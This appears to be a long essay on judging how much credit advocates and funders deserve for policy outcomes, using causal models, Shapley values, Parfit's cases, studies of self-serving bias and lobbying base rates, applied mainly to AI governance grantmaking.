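We get that answer only if our model includes whether the official opened each memo. If the model covers only who sent a memo and whether the policy followed, B also counts as a cause. Halpern and Pearl accept that a causal claim holds only relative to a particular model and call this "a feature of our model, not a bug". An organisation that says "we published the idea and the government adopted it" is relying on the crude model. Halpern and Pearl's definition belongs to a family that *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) calls by far the most influential, though it counts dozens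 of papers that try to improve on it.

Chockler and Halpern extend it from a yes or no to a *degree of responsibility*:

degree of responsibility = 1/(N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of changes we must make to the circumstances before the outcome depends on this actor. If a candidate wins 6–5, every vote for him is already decisive, so N is 0 and each of those voters has a responsibility of 1. If he wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before one vote mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. Two think tanks that send equally good memos, both of which the official reads and uses, have a responsibility of 1/2 each.

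This seems close to how people ordinarily judge. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of the psychology of explanation, describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people assigned responsibility to members of a group playing a triangle-counting game. The measure predicted their answers better than a simple counterfactual test did, though this is only evidence about people's intuitions, which may be wrong.

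Degrees of responsibility fix the undercount but not the overcount. Three actors who were all necessary still have a responsibility of 1 each, and the eleven voters have 11/6 between them. The figure measures how close someone came to being indispensable, and we can't use it to divide up the total credit.

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of *blame*, which is the responsibility that an agent should have expected to bear, given what she knew beforehand or ought to have known. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and he dies, but only one rifle holds live bullets, and nobody knows which. The man with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. In much the same way, when a funder makes ten similar grants, expecting one to succeed but unable to say which, the ten decisions deserve equal credit even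 though only one grant will be responsible for the success.

### Parfit's rescue missions

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought it was a mistake to divide up a joint result. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), his chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" lists as the first mistake the "share-of-the-total view", which holds that each member of a group that does some good has produced an equal part of it.

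In Derek Parfit's First Rescue Mission, floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. You are one of five people available, but you could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If all five of you go to the platform, your equal share of the credit is twenty lives, which is more than ten. But the other four would have saved the miners without you, so if you join them, the ten other people die and no more miners are saved.

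In the Second Rescue Mission, saving the hundred miners takes all four available people, including you, but you could instead save fifty others by yourself. Your share of the miners' rescue would be only twenty-five lives, so on this view you should leave, even though the hundred miners would then die.

The but-for test gives the right answer in both cases. Parfit concludes that we should do whatever benefits people most. On this view, each of the four rescuers in the second case counts as having saved all hundred miners, with the help of the others, and he sees no problem with that. The figure measures what would be lost if one rescuer walked away, so four such figures need not add up to a hundred.

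Parfit had more difficulty with cases where causes are redundant. Suppose two men shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. Neither man makes a difference, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. In 1984 Parfit answered that they acted wrongly because they harmed the victim together. He defined the group responsible as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. The word "smallest" excludes uninvolved people, such as Fred Astaire in his example. But there isn't always a single smallest group. If five people stand on the platform when four are enough to save the miners, the miners would have died if any two had stayed away, so there are ten equally small groups.

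Parfit later changed his mind. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, he says of his earlier appeal to groups that "the mistake was mine". He thought we could judge each person separately, by what that person had reason to believe. If neither gunman knew about the other, each had reason to think he was ending a life, and that is enough to condemn him. By the same reasoning, a think tank that had no reason to expect a rival's proposal can have made a good decision even though its work changed nothing.

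According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Eggleston thought Parfit's original position committed him to the view that merely taking part can matter morally, which would be hard to reconcile with his rejection of shares. Funders face the question of whether taking part matters whenever a grantee reports that it "was part of the coalition" behind a law. Shrader-Frechette's more practical complaint, in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics* (1987), was that Parfit assumes it is easy to trace chains of harm and work out each person's responsibility within a group. In Parfit's rescue missions the reader knows exactly how many people the lift needs, but nobody knows how many people a policy needs.

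### Shapley values

If someone does want shares that add up, the best-known method is the *Shapley value*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Imagine the actors joining one at a time, and give each the value that she adds when she arrives. Then average over every order in which they could have joined. For an actor *i* among *n* actors,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

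The sum runs over every group S that leaves out *i*, including the empty one. |S| is the number of actors in S, and v(S) is the value those actors would have achieved by themselves. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before *i*, and the second is the value *i* adds by joining them.

Suppose a policy needs an official and at least one of two think tanks, A and B. The policy is worth 1 if adopted and 0 otherwise. Think tank A adds value only if it arrives after the official and before B, which happens in one of the six possible orders, so A gets 1/6, and so does B. The official adds value whenever she arrives after at least one think tank, which happens in four of the six orders, so she gets 2/3. Under the but-for test, the official gets 1 and the think tanks get nothing.

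| Case | But-for test | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three actors, all necessary | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Two think tanks, either sufficient | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| An official and either of two think tanks | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| The same, but the official read only A's memo | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1/2, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| An 11–0 vote, for each voter | 0 | 1/6 | 1/11 |

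In the fourth row, the Shapley value gives B as much credit as A, even though the official never opened B's memo, because the value depends on what each group could have achieved rather than on what actually happened.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argued that people in effective altruism should use Shapley values instead of simple counterfactuals, partly because of their properties. The shares always add up to the total, and the order in which actors contributed doesn't affect them. Actors who contribute equally get equal shares, and an actor who never adds anything gets nothing. The Shapley value is the only rule that has these properties and also meets a condition about adding credit across separate steps.

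He also gives examples where the counterfactual seems to fail. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus at about the same time, so neither had any counterfactual impact, while the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. If ten people copy and release a harmful AI model, and the first release does all the damage, each can say that the other nine would have done it anyway. The Shapley value assigns each a tenth of the damage. In a third example, a job has three qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle, and whoever gets it will do 100 units of good. The counterfactual gives the organisation all 100 and the applicants none, while the Shapley value gives the organisation 75 and each applicant about 8. The same question arises for programmes that place people in government, since someone else would usually have taken the post.

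His main example is about choosing where to give. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly pay for a $2,000 project worth 15 units, or each can pay for a separate $1,000 project worth 10. Each donor would be a but-for cause of all 15 units in the joint project, so it looks better to each of them than a separate project. If both reason this way, they produce 15 units instead of 20. Each donor's Shapley share of the joint project is only 7.5, so donors who maximise their Shapley value choose the separate projects.

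The example is less damaging to counterfactual reasoning than it looks. If Bob is going to fund a separate project, Alice does best by funding the other separate project, because her $1,000 would achieve nothing in a half-funded joint project. But-for reasoning leads them to the worse result only if each expects the other to fund a separate project. They could avoid this by talking to each other, and Parfit, who discussed cases with this structure in 1988, thought that two people who know they share a goal can usually predict that the other will aim for the best outcome.

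### Dividing past credit and choosing the next grant

The rescue missions also give a reason not to use Shapley values to make decisions. In the second mission, your Shapley value is twenty-five lives if you join and fifty if you leave. David Manheim's *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* defended Shapley values as "indisputably correct" where people cooperate. In the long dispute that followed in the comments, one side cited Parfit and the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks that Shapley values make sense only while other people's decisions are still "live". Once the others have committed, their choices are part of the circumstances. When only one live decision-maker is left, the Shapley value and the counterfactual value are equal.

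Manheim accepted Ord's condition but thought that large funders nearly always meet it, because they give year after year and other funders adjust. He objected to an analysis by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, which treated other funders' money as something GiveWell's own grants might displace. He argued that nobody really moves last in a repeated game. This is a fair point about a funder as big as Coefficient Giving, whose plans other donors watch, but it is weaker for someone with $50,000 to give once.

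If three vaccine teams each have an independent 50% chance of success and one vaccine is enough, the probability that a given team is the only one to succeed is 0.5³ = 12.5%. The three counterfactual impacts then add up to 37.5% of the value of a vaccine, even though the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. Manheim argued that funders who relied on the 12.5% might support none of the teams, even when a vaccine was clearly worth the money. A commenter replied that 12.5% is the right figure for a team that knows the other two will go ahead, but not if the other two are still deciding.

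The commenter then supposed that a vaccine is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2. The expected gain is 2 with one team, 2 with two teams and 1 with all three. If all three could take part, each has a Shapley value of (0.875 × 8)/3 − 2 = 1/3. If teams join whenever their Shapley value is positive, all three join and half the possible gain is lost. By counterfactual reasoning, the third team should stay out, since it would add 0.125 × 8 = 1 and cost 2. Vasco Grilo, another commenter, answered that teams should compare the Shapley value per dollar with their other options, so a positive value is not enough. That makes the rule more sensible, but the Shapley value per dollar still doesn't measure what the third team's money would add.

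A donor choosing her next grant is usually in the third team's position. She needs to know what her money would change, given what others are likely to do. A fair share of the eventual credit may be a poor guide to this, because it can be high for a think tank that duplicates three others and low for a small organisation that is one of a dozen, all of them needed. Shapley values are more useful for looking back, because a foundation can use them to compare its grantees' records without counting the same law several times.

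Even for that purpose, someone has to estimate what each possible group of actors would have achieved. Three actors can form eight groups, counting the empty one, and ten actors can form 1,024. We can observe what one of those groups achieved, but we have to guess the rest. Manheim concedes that Shapley values require knowledge of other people's strategies that "we don't have". In the example with the official, suppose there was a 50% chance that she would have acted with no think tank at all. Each think tank's share then falls from 1/6 to 1/12. If she would certainly have acted, their shares are zero. Calculating the shares therefore still requires answering the but-for question about the ministry, along with many others.

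The shares also depend on who counts as one actor. If the policy needed two separate officials instead of one, each think tank's share would again be 1/12. If the two think tanks merged, their joint share would rise from 1/3 to 1/2, though no one had done anything more. In an invented vaccination campaign that Sempere describes, a charity that sends reminders gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations when the government counts as one actor, and about 45,000 when it counts as ten agencies. The charity is more cost-effective than the government in both cases, so a ranking can stay the same even when the amounts of credit change.

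### Policies that would have come anyway, but later

The question "Would the policy have happened without us?" often needs a date, because a government that passed a law in 2025 might otherwise have passed it in 2026. Parfit mentions a similar move in the theory of causation, where some writers argue that each gunman's shot was necessary because without it the victim would have died a slightly different death. A think tank can likewise fail the but-for test for the law itself but pass it for the law's passage in 2025, or for the inclusion of a particular clause. Such claims are legitimate, but they matter only as much as the difference they describe. In another of Parfit's cases, a man has swallowed a deadly poison, and someone else kills him painlessly just before it takes effect. We would say that the second person killed him, though the act shortened his life by only a few minutes.

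A reviewer can estimate the *speed-up*, the time by which some work brought an outcome forward. If there is a 30% chance that a campaign brought a policy forward by 12 months, and otherwise it changed nothing, the expected speed-up is 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 months. The campaign's expected benefit is then 3.6 times the policy's monthly benefit. An organisation that reports "we won the policy" claims far more than that.

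A reviewer can add the two kinds of effect together. Suppose the policy will last ten years, and there is also a 10% chance that the government would never have adopted it. That adds 0.1 × 120 = 12 months, for a total of 15.6 expected months. More than three quarters of the total comes from that 10% chance, so the reviewer should spend most of her effort on whether the government would have adopted the policy at all.

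The value of a speed-up depends on what happens during the time gained. Bringing a safety rule forward by a year may achieve a great deal if a dangerous system appears that year, and nothing if none does. If the policy is harmful, the speed-up adds to the harm. Speed-ups also have the 300% problem, since three groups that were each necessary for a 12-month speed-up can each claim all 12 months, or 36 in total.

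### An advocate who cannot tell

Josh Morrison runs 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit that campaigned for faster use of R21, a malaria vaccine. Before the vaccine could be widely distributed, it needed "prequalification" from the World Health Organization (WHO), a check of its quality and safety. From public sources and conversations with insiders, Morrison and his colleagues came to believe that friction, and possibly political pressure, was slowing this down. They called on the WHO to publish a timeline, asked the philosopher Peter Singer to include the request in an opinion piece, raised the matter with people involved, and encouraged journalists to ask about it. They expected to wait until at least January, and probably longer, but a few days before Christmas 2023 a journalist sent them a WHO press release saying the vaccine had been prequalified that morning.

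Morrison says they don't know whether it happened sooner because of 1Day Sooner. He can describe a plausible way for the campaign to have worked. Press officers at the organisations involved were probably getting questions from major news outlets, which may have made a quick decision more attractive. The timing fits that explanation, but it would fit equally well if the WHO had been nearly finished all along and outsiders had misjudged its progress. The campaigners' only estimate of what would have happened without them was their own forecast, which they made because they could not see inside the process.

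The simplest form of the but-for test doesn't help here, because the WHO would very probably have prequalified the vaccine eventually. The campaign therefore gets no credit for the approval itself, only for any speed-up. A 30% chance that it saved one month gives an expected speed-up of about nine days, which could easily justify a small campaign when the disease kills hundreds of thousands of people a year. But the 30% and the month are both guesses, and the evidence does little to rule out a 3% chance of saving a week, which gives an expected speed-up of about five hours.

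Morrison had clearer evidence of his influence in an earlier campaign to reimburse kidney donors. He saw some of the Trump administration's text before it came out and had a good view of how officials reached their decisions. He is fairly confident that his work there was a but-for cause. Even so, he warns that people with inside access may not be able to tell whether the process would have gone ahead without them, and that decision-makers often have a reason to flatter the people who lobbied them.

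## Who claims credit, and how far to believe them

Morrison was unusually frank about how little he knew. A donor usually hears about influence from advocates like him, the officials they lobbied, or the opponents they beat. These people have often seen things that no public record shows, but nearly all of them stand to gain or lose from what they tell her. Some have reasons to exaggerate an advocate's role and others to play it down, so she can't correct for their bias by discounting every claim by the same percentage.

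### Why people overestimate their own part

An advocate can overclaim without meaning to deceive anyone. In *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution* (1979), Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked the spouses in 37 married couples, separately, who did what at home. For each of 20 activities, such as making breakfast and causing arguments, each spouse marked a point on a line from "primarily wife" to "primarily husband". If they agreed, their shares would add up to 100%. The total was higher for 27 of the couples and 16 of the activities, though the average excess was only a few percent.

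The couples overclaimed for unflattering activities too, so vanity can't be the whole explanation. Ross and Sicoly attributed much of the overclaiming to memory. When asked for examples, spouses listed about 11 of their own contributions and 8 of their partner's, and people with more lopsided lists tended to overclaim more. Similarly, a think tank analyst remembers the briefings she gave but has never seen the memo that the ministry's own economists wrote.

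Juliana Schroeder, Eugene Caruso and Nicholas Epley expected people to overclaim more in larger groups, where there is more work by others to overlook. In *Many Hands Make Overlooked Work* (2016), they asked academics who had co-written articles and MBA students in study groups how much of the work they had done. Overclaiming increased with group size, and two experiments that varied group size directly gave the same result. People overclaimed less when they had to consider the other members' contributions, which suggests that funders could easily improve grant reports by asking who else worked on the policy before asking what the grantee did.

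If each member of a group overestimates her share of the credit by five percentage points, the claims total 110% for two people and 200% for twenty. Some of this excess may come from random error rather than bias, because someone whose true share is 3% can guess much too high but can't guess more than three points too low. Either way, a donor should expect the claims of a thirty-member coalition to be more inflated than those of two partners.

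These experiments asked about shares, which have to add up to 100%. Claims that a result wouldn't have happened but for the grantee's work don't have to, so a foundation should find out which kind of claim each grantee is making before it accuses anyone of exaggeration.

People explain their successes differently from their failures, and memory also doesn't account for that difference. *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* (Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues, 2004) is a meta-analysis of 266 studies of how people explain good and bad events in their lives. On average, people were much more inclined to attribute good events than bad ones to something lasting about themselves (*d* = 0.96). The gap was larger in American samples (1.05) than in Asian ones (0.30), so it isn't a fixed feature of the human mind.

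An organisation with this habit will credit a law to its strategy and blame a defeat on Congress. That may sometimes be correct, because a group's year of work to pass a bill explains the bill's success better than its failure. The studies also mostly tested individuals, whereas colleagues write an impact report together and a board may check it. Colleagues can correct one another's memories, but they share the same incentives.

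### What donors reward

Politicians also want credit for decisions that many people made. In *How Words and Money Cultivate a Personal Vote* (2012), Justin Grimmer, Solomon Messing and Sean Westwood used press releases and experiments to study how members of the US Congress claim credit for federal spending in their districts. Messages that claimed credit won legislators more support than other non-partisan messages. People responded more to the number of messages than to the amount of money they mentioned. Most constituents lack the information and motivation to find out who obtained the money, so a legislator can gain more support by announcing five small grants than by announcing one large one.

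Donors to policy work have more motivation than voters but often not much more information, so a nonprofit can survive without achieving anything. *What I didn't expect about being a funder*, an essay by a grantmaker, contrasts nonprofits with companies, which run out of money if customers don't want what they sell. An ineffective nonprofit can carry on for as long as "they can tell a compelling story to donors". Some of these stories are true, but a nonprofit's funding doesn't depend on their truth in the way a company's revenue depends on selling what customers want.

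Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, described a typical case in 2026. A grantee's report presented its 20 policy recommendations as a success. When pressed, the grantee said that only four of them had been implemented, even partially. That could be a very good result for a small organisation, or a poor one if the government had already planned all four. Lewars doesn't claim to know which. He objects that the grantee reported how many recommendations it made, which it controlled, and that the donor had never asked how many were implemented.

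In another of his cases, an organisation reported that someone it had placed in government had written a memo about a decision on AI safety, and that the memo had reached the National Security Council, which advises the US president on security. About a week before that report, the administration had ignored the memo and done the exact opposite of what it recommended. The organisation's claim was true, and it shows that the placement gave someone access to an important decision. But a donor who heard only that claim would probably assume that the memo had done some good.

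The first of these reports counts outputs (what the organisation produced), but the donor wants to know about outcomes (what changed in the world). Outputs are easier to count and are available in time for the annual report. Someone who had worked inside a charity replied to Lewars that tracking results takes more time than he allows, especially when several funders each negotiate their own measures. An organisation may report its 20 recommendations simply because nobody has paid it to follow them up.

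An advocacy group that announces only its successes can mislead a donor, even if every announcement is about an outcome. Suppose the group works on eight policies, each of which has a 20% chance of passing whatever the group does. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%, so a group with no influence will usually have a victory to announce. The donor can detect this only if she has the list of all eight policies, preferably written beforehand with the group's own estimate of each one's chance of passing.

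Lewars has an interest here, because his firm, Ultra Philanthropy, employs a specialist in monitoring grants. He recommends that people who give more than $1 million a year hire a consultant or a firm like his. He doesn't name the organisations in either case, so nobody else can hear their side. But he also praises some advocates for pointing him to language in a law and showing how it came from their work, which suggests he isn't attacking the whole field.

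He cites a survey by Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit, of donors who "earn to give", meaning that they take well-paid jobs to give much of the money away. By his account, 13 of 22 major donors couldn't tell whether AI governance work achieves anything, including four of the six who worked at leading AI companies and nine of the other 16. Working close to the technology didn't obviously help, though the numbers are too small to show a real difference.

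Even if the 22 were a random sample of such donors, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 77%. The survey also measures what donors know, so they might give the same answer about useless work as about effective work that nobody had explained to them. Future Matters blames poor legibility, which means outsiders can't easily see what the work achieves. Lewars thinks donors are to blame for not asking the right questions at the right time.

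Future Matters works in the field it surveyed. Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give to charity, says it runs standing coordination groups and has granted it $301,600. On its donation page, Future Matters advertises research that finds policy options which "can be 1000 times more impactful than baseline proposals". A donor who can't tell whether AI governance achieves anything can't check this claim either. To support it, Future Matters would have to publish the baseline, the estimated effects of the baseline and the alternative, and the uncertainty in each estimate. Even then, it would only have compared the policies' possible effects, without showing that its research got any of them adopted.

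Better records might not help much if funders didn't use them. Jason Green-Lowe led the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that the large AI safety donors declined to fund. In an essay, he complained that these donors judge most governance grants informally, without written scoring criteria, and that friendly relations with researchers may bias them. The rejection gives him a reason to think so, but he says he showed the essay to the five largest institutional donors before publishing it and that none of their corrections changed his main point. If he is right, grantees gain more from being liked by a few grantmakers than from keeping an honest record of their failures.

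### Reasons to keep quiet

The same organisation may have good reasons to say less than it knows. A minister who has adopted a think tank's idea usually wants the public to think it was hers, or at least that her department reached it independently. If the think tank announces that it wrote her policy, she may stop working with it. According to Lewars, Future Matters also says that claiming credit in public can damage an organisation's most important relationships.

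American charities may also understate their influence in annual reports because tax law limits how much lobbying they can do. A cautious charity may write that its research "informed" a bill when its staff privately believe that they got it passed. Former staff who now work in government may not be free to describe the meetings at which they made a difference.

Funders sometimes keep quiet too. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, has acknowledged that its association with effective altruism makes it hard to publicise some of its policy grants. Political groups can also conceal who funds them. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* discusses Public First Action, a campaign group that favours AI safety rules. It is a type of American nonprofit that can pay for political campaigning without naming its donors.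 The article also finds gaps in disclosure on the other side, where OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife give to the pro-industry group Leading the Future in a "personal capacity". Transformer's criticism of AI safety groups is more credible because it runs against the likely sympathies of a publication funded mainly by Coefficient Giving.

If outsiders don't know who paid for a campaign, they can't work out what share of the credit for its results a given donor should get, or count the failed campaigns the same donor paid for.

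Green-Lowe's group also shows how hard it is for an advocate to satisfy both donors and Congress. When he appealed for donations online, a commenter complained that the group's achievements were hard to verify and said he would struggle to raise millions of dollars a year unless he was more public about the work. But publicity might have lost him some of the access to Congress that he was asking donors to pay for. Organisations in this position may tell donors in private what they would never put in a report. In private they have no diplomatic reason to understate their achievements, but they still want the money, so donors should expect more exaggeration there than in public.

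Public claims of credit can be useless as evidence of influence. Suppose that half of the groups that influenced a policy claim credit for it, while the other half stay silent to protect their contacts. If half of the groups with no influence also claim credit, the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1, and neither a claim nor silence should change the donor's mind. If three quarters of the groups with no influence claim credit, the ratio for a claim is 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67, and a group that claims credit is less likely to have had influence than one that stays silent. Nobody has measured these proportions for AI governance.

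### What officials and opponents say

An official who took part in a decision can often say more about it than any advocate. But Morrison warned that decision-makers have reasons to flatter the people who lobby them. An official can easily tell a think tank that its paper was "enormously helpful", and doing so may bring her free research or praise in the press. The compliment doesn't mean she would have acted differently without the paper. In public, her incentives change because she wants the credit herself.

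Muehlhauser used the report on Soviet nuclear weapons as his model of a successful grant, but accounts of its influence differ. Senator Nunn credited the report, while Ash Carter, who co-wrote it, recalled that the senators already had a similar plan. Carter had a strong incentive to claim credit for a famous law, so his account deserves more weight than if it had enlarged his role. It still isn't conclusive, because he may have credited the senators out of politeness.

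Officials asked what influenced them tend to name whatever is easy to remember and comfortable to admit. When someone who works in communications asked people in Washington what had made politicians take AI safety more seriously, they overwhelmingly named the short public statement on the risk of extinction from AI that the Center for AI Safety published in 2023. That is fairly good evidence that the statement mattered. But it was also easy to remember, because hundreds of experts signed it and newspapers around the world covered it, and officials had no reason to be embarrassed about noticing it. They might never mention a private briefing from a billionaire's grantee, even if it mattered just as much.

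Research on policy disputes suggests that a donor shouldn't treat opponents' complaints about an organisation's power as proof of its influence. Opponents have no wish to help the organisation raise money, but they know less about its work and may exaggerate its power. In *The Devil Shift* (1987), Paul Sabatier, Susan Hunter and Susan McLaughlin studied people involved in a long fight over land use and water quality at Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada. They found that people on each side tended to see their opponents as more powerful and more malicious than others did. Describing an enemy as powerful also helps a group to excuse past defeats and rally supporters.

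Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy's money helped pay for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. The placements were real, but to show that the network "took over", someone would have to find decisions that the fellows changed. Critics have made similar claims about CSET. Funders of such programmes list the same placements as achievements, but this doesn't corroborate the critics' claims, because both sides have a reason to treat a job as influence. Supporters want to show that the money worked, and critics want to show that it bought too much.

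Some critics explain the success of these ideas in a way that gives the network less credit. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, argues in a position paper that thinking about long-term AI risk appeals to powerful decision-makers because it seems clear and neutral and avoids more contentious political questions. If so, officials may have adopted the ideas because they were convenient, and might have found them without much help. AlgorithmWatch means this as a criticism of the ideas, but it is also a rival explanation for a donor to rule out before she credits the people who promoted them.

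### The verbs in impact reports

An organisation's impact report is often the only account that a small donor will read, and much of the meaning depends on its verbs.

GovAI's report for 2025 gives examples of places that alumni of its programmes "went on to", including the US Senate, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. A list of names and posts would be enough to check this. GovAI doesn't claim that it got them the jobs, but that is presumably why a donor is supposed to care. To support that stronger claim, GovAI could compare its alumni with applicants it narrowly rejected. If half of those applicants also found jobs in government or at AI companies, the programmes changed fewer careers than the list suggests. A few examples also don't show how many alumni did something less impressive. And getting someone into a government job is only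 an intermediate step, as the memo that the administration ignored shows.

Convergence, a research organisation that studies scenarios for advanced AI, hosted a conference in Boston on the economics of AI with the forecasting site Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. According to Convergence's 2024 impact review, the work "established" new research priorities and collaborations, which are "now informing" projects at Convergence and its partners. The conference and its 200-page report certainly exist. But an organisation can set its own priorities whenever it likes, so the claim about Convergence's projects is hard to get wrong. The claim about its partners is more informative, but supporting it would require a named project, the partner's account of what changed after the conference, and some reason to think that the partner wouldn't have changed course anyway.

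Forethought, which researches how society should prepare for advanced AI, uses verbs of different strengths on its donation page, among them "informed", "contributed to" and "led to the creation of". Each needs its own kind of proof:

- "Informed" requires evidence that a decision-maker read the work and used it, such as a draft that changed afterwards. It is compatible with no effect on the final decision.
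- "Contributed to" requires a particular thing that the work supplied, such as an argument or a clause, and some sign that this helped to bring about the result. A fair statement would also name the other contributors.
- "Led to the creation of" suggests that the new project or organisation wouldn't exist without the work, or at least not yet. The best evidence would come from its founders, particularly emails or plans from before they encountered the research. If they were already looking for office space, the verb is too strong.

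In a separate fundraising post, Forethought claims to have "influenced some important decisions". Readers can't check this because the post doesn't name the decisions or the people who made them. Forethought may have left out these details to be discreet, in which case it could give them to a referee whom both it and the donor trust. Without a check of that kind, the claim should count for very little, even if it is true.

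Forethought also publishes endorsements from well-informed people, including Joe Carlsmith, formerly of Open Philanthropy, and Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind. The fundraising post says that Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, have evaluated the group and are recommending it to donors they know. These endorsements are real evidence of the research's quality, because the endorsers can judge it better than most donors. They are weaker evidence that the research influenced decisions, because the endorsers may know about that influence only from Forethought. Several endorsers also belong to the same small professional world, so five endorsements may reflect only one or two independent opinions.

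Some donors have begun to set the standard of proof before they look at the results. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* specifies what would count as success for 18 AI safety projects that were seeking money in July 2026. Transluce, for instance, which makes tools for examining AI models, would count as a success only if a leading AI company or a government AI safety institute documented using those tools in an official evaluation. Passing citations and attention on social media don't qualify. Even this would show only that someone used the tools, since the evaluators might have reached the same findings with other software. The exercise also left out projects that aim to raise public awareness because they didn't fit the chosen kind of outcome. A donor who applied such a standard to every grant would end up favouring work that leaves official records, whether or not it has the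 most influence.

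## Testing a claim of influence

Before a reviewer reads a grantee's evidence that it changed a policy, she should estimate how plausible the claim is. This estimate is her prior for Bayes' rule, and a good starting point is the *base rate*, which is how often efforts of that kind succeed. Nobody seems to have counted successes and failures across AI governance, so she has to draw on research into lobbying, briefings and policy trials.

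### How often policy changes when people lobby

Studies of lobbying often start from famous fights, which makes policy look easier to change than it is. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues instead drew organisations at random from lobbying disclosure reports, with more active organisations more likely to be chosen. They asked a lobbyist at each to name the most recent federal issue he or she had dealt with. The resulting 98 issues ranged from trade with China to pay for clinical social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

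Policy had not changed on almost seven in ten issues after two years, or on six in ten after four. When it did change, the change was usually large. Lobbying on 62 of the 98 issues lasted at least six years, so it is ordinary for a three-year grant to end without a new law.

Policy changed on four in ten of the issues, but that figure is not a success rate for lobbyists. The average issue had about 23 major advocates, some of whom wanted opposite things, and about 40% of all the advocates were government officials. A group with no influence that took up similar issues would still see policy change on roughly four in ten of them, though not always in the direction it wanted.

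Money made less difference than the administration's position. Other things being equal, defenders of an existing policy had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years when the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29% chance when it was. Advocates of change had a 17% chance of success if they were in the poorest fifth of sides relative to their opponents, and a 32% chance if they were in the richest fifth.

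If the White House already wanted a policy, it would probably have come without the help of a small network of experts with friends in government. The experts have a much better claim to influence if they can show that they persuaded the White House to want it. Baumgartner and colleagues also have the least evidence on agency rulemaking, where such networks often work. They interviewed lobbyists who dealt mainly with Congress, so they may have missed rules that an agency wrote by itself.

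### What briefings and trials change

An experiment in Brazil comes closer to measuring a causal effect. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, worked with an association of municipalities whose convention drew the mayors of 1,818 towns. They invited 881 of the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research into letters reminding people to pay their taxes. They asked local officials 15 to 24 months later whether the town was sending such letters. Of the towns whose mayors had not been invited, 32% were. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points.

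Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so an invitation raised adoption by about 0.379 × 10 = 3.8 points, or one extra town for every 26 invitations. Even among towns whose mayors attended, most that sent letters would probably have sent them anyway. About 42% of the attending mayors' towns sent letters, assuming they would otherwise have done so at the same rate as the uninvited towns. If the session also discouraged no town from sending letters, 10/42, or 24%, of those that sent them did so because of the session.

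The letters were cheap and simple, and a mayor could order them without asking anyone. A rule on advanced AI needs agreement from several departments and usually has opponents, so the Brazilian result may be close to the largest effect a single briefing can have. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that a plain recommendation might have worked as well as the research did.

Governments do not always act on evidence, even when they helped to produce it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) tracked 73 trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that tests small changes to government letters and emails. The cities adopted only 27% of the new versions, although they had helped to design them and had cleared the legal and political obstacles beforehand.

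The strength of the evidence had surprisingly little effect on whether cities adopted a message. They adopted 30% of the versions that had clearly worked and 25% of those that had apparently backfired. Cities adopted the new version far more often when they had already been sending something similar (14 of 21 trials, or 67%) than when the message was new (6 of 52, or 12%). The gap was just as wide between departments of the same city, and DellaVigna and colleagues attribute it mainly to organisational inertia. Adoption was also more common where the staff member who had worked on the trial was still at the city (33% against 19%), though with so few trials that difference could be chance.

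An expert network will probably find it much easier to change a clause in a rule that an agency is already rewriting than to get a new institution built. But if a new institution does appear, somebody must have overcome a good deal of inertia, so a reviewer has more reason to look for that person.

### Experiments on legislators

Political scientists have also persuaded advocates to let them choose at random which legislators to approach. In one such experiment, constituents phoned some Michigan state legislators and asked them to support a particular bill. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports that legislators who received at least one call were 11–12% more likely to support the bill. This means about 12 percentage points, according to the working-paper abstract quoted in Washington Monthly.

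Changing a law takes much more than persuading one legislator. *Writing Your Representatives*, an online review that draws on such experiments, estimates that changing the result of a vote in the Michigan legislature would take about 17,000 messages. Its author favours messaging campaigns but rates none of the evidence for them as strong.

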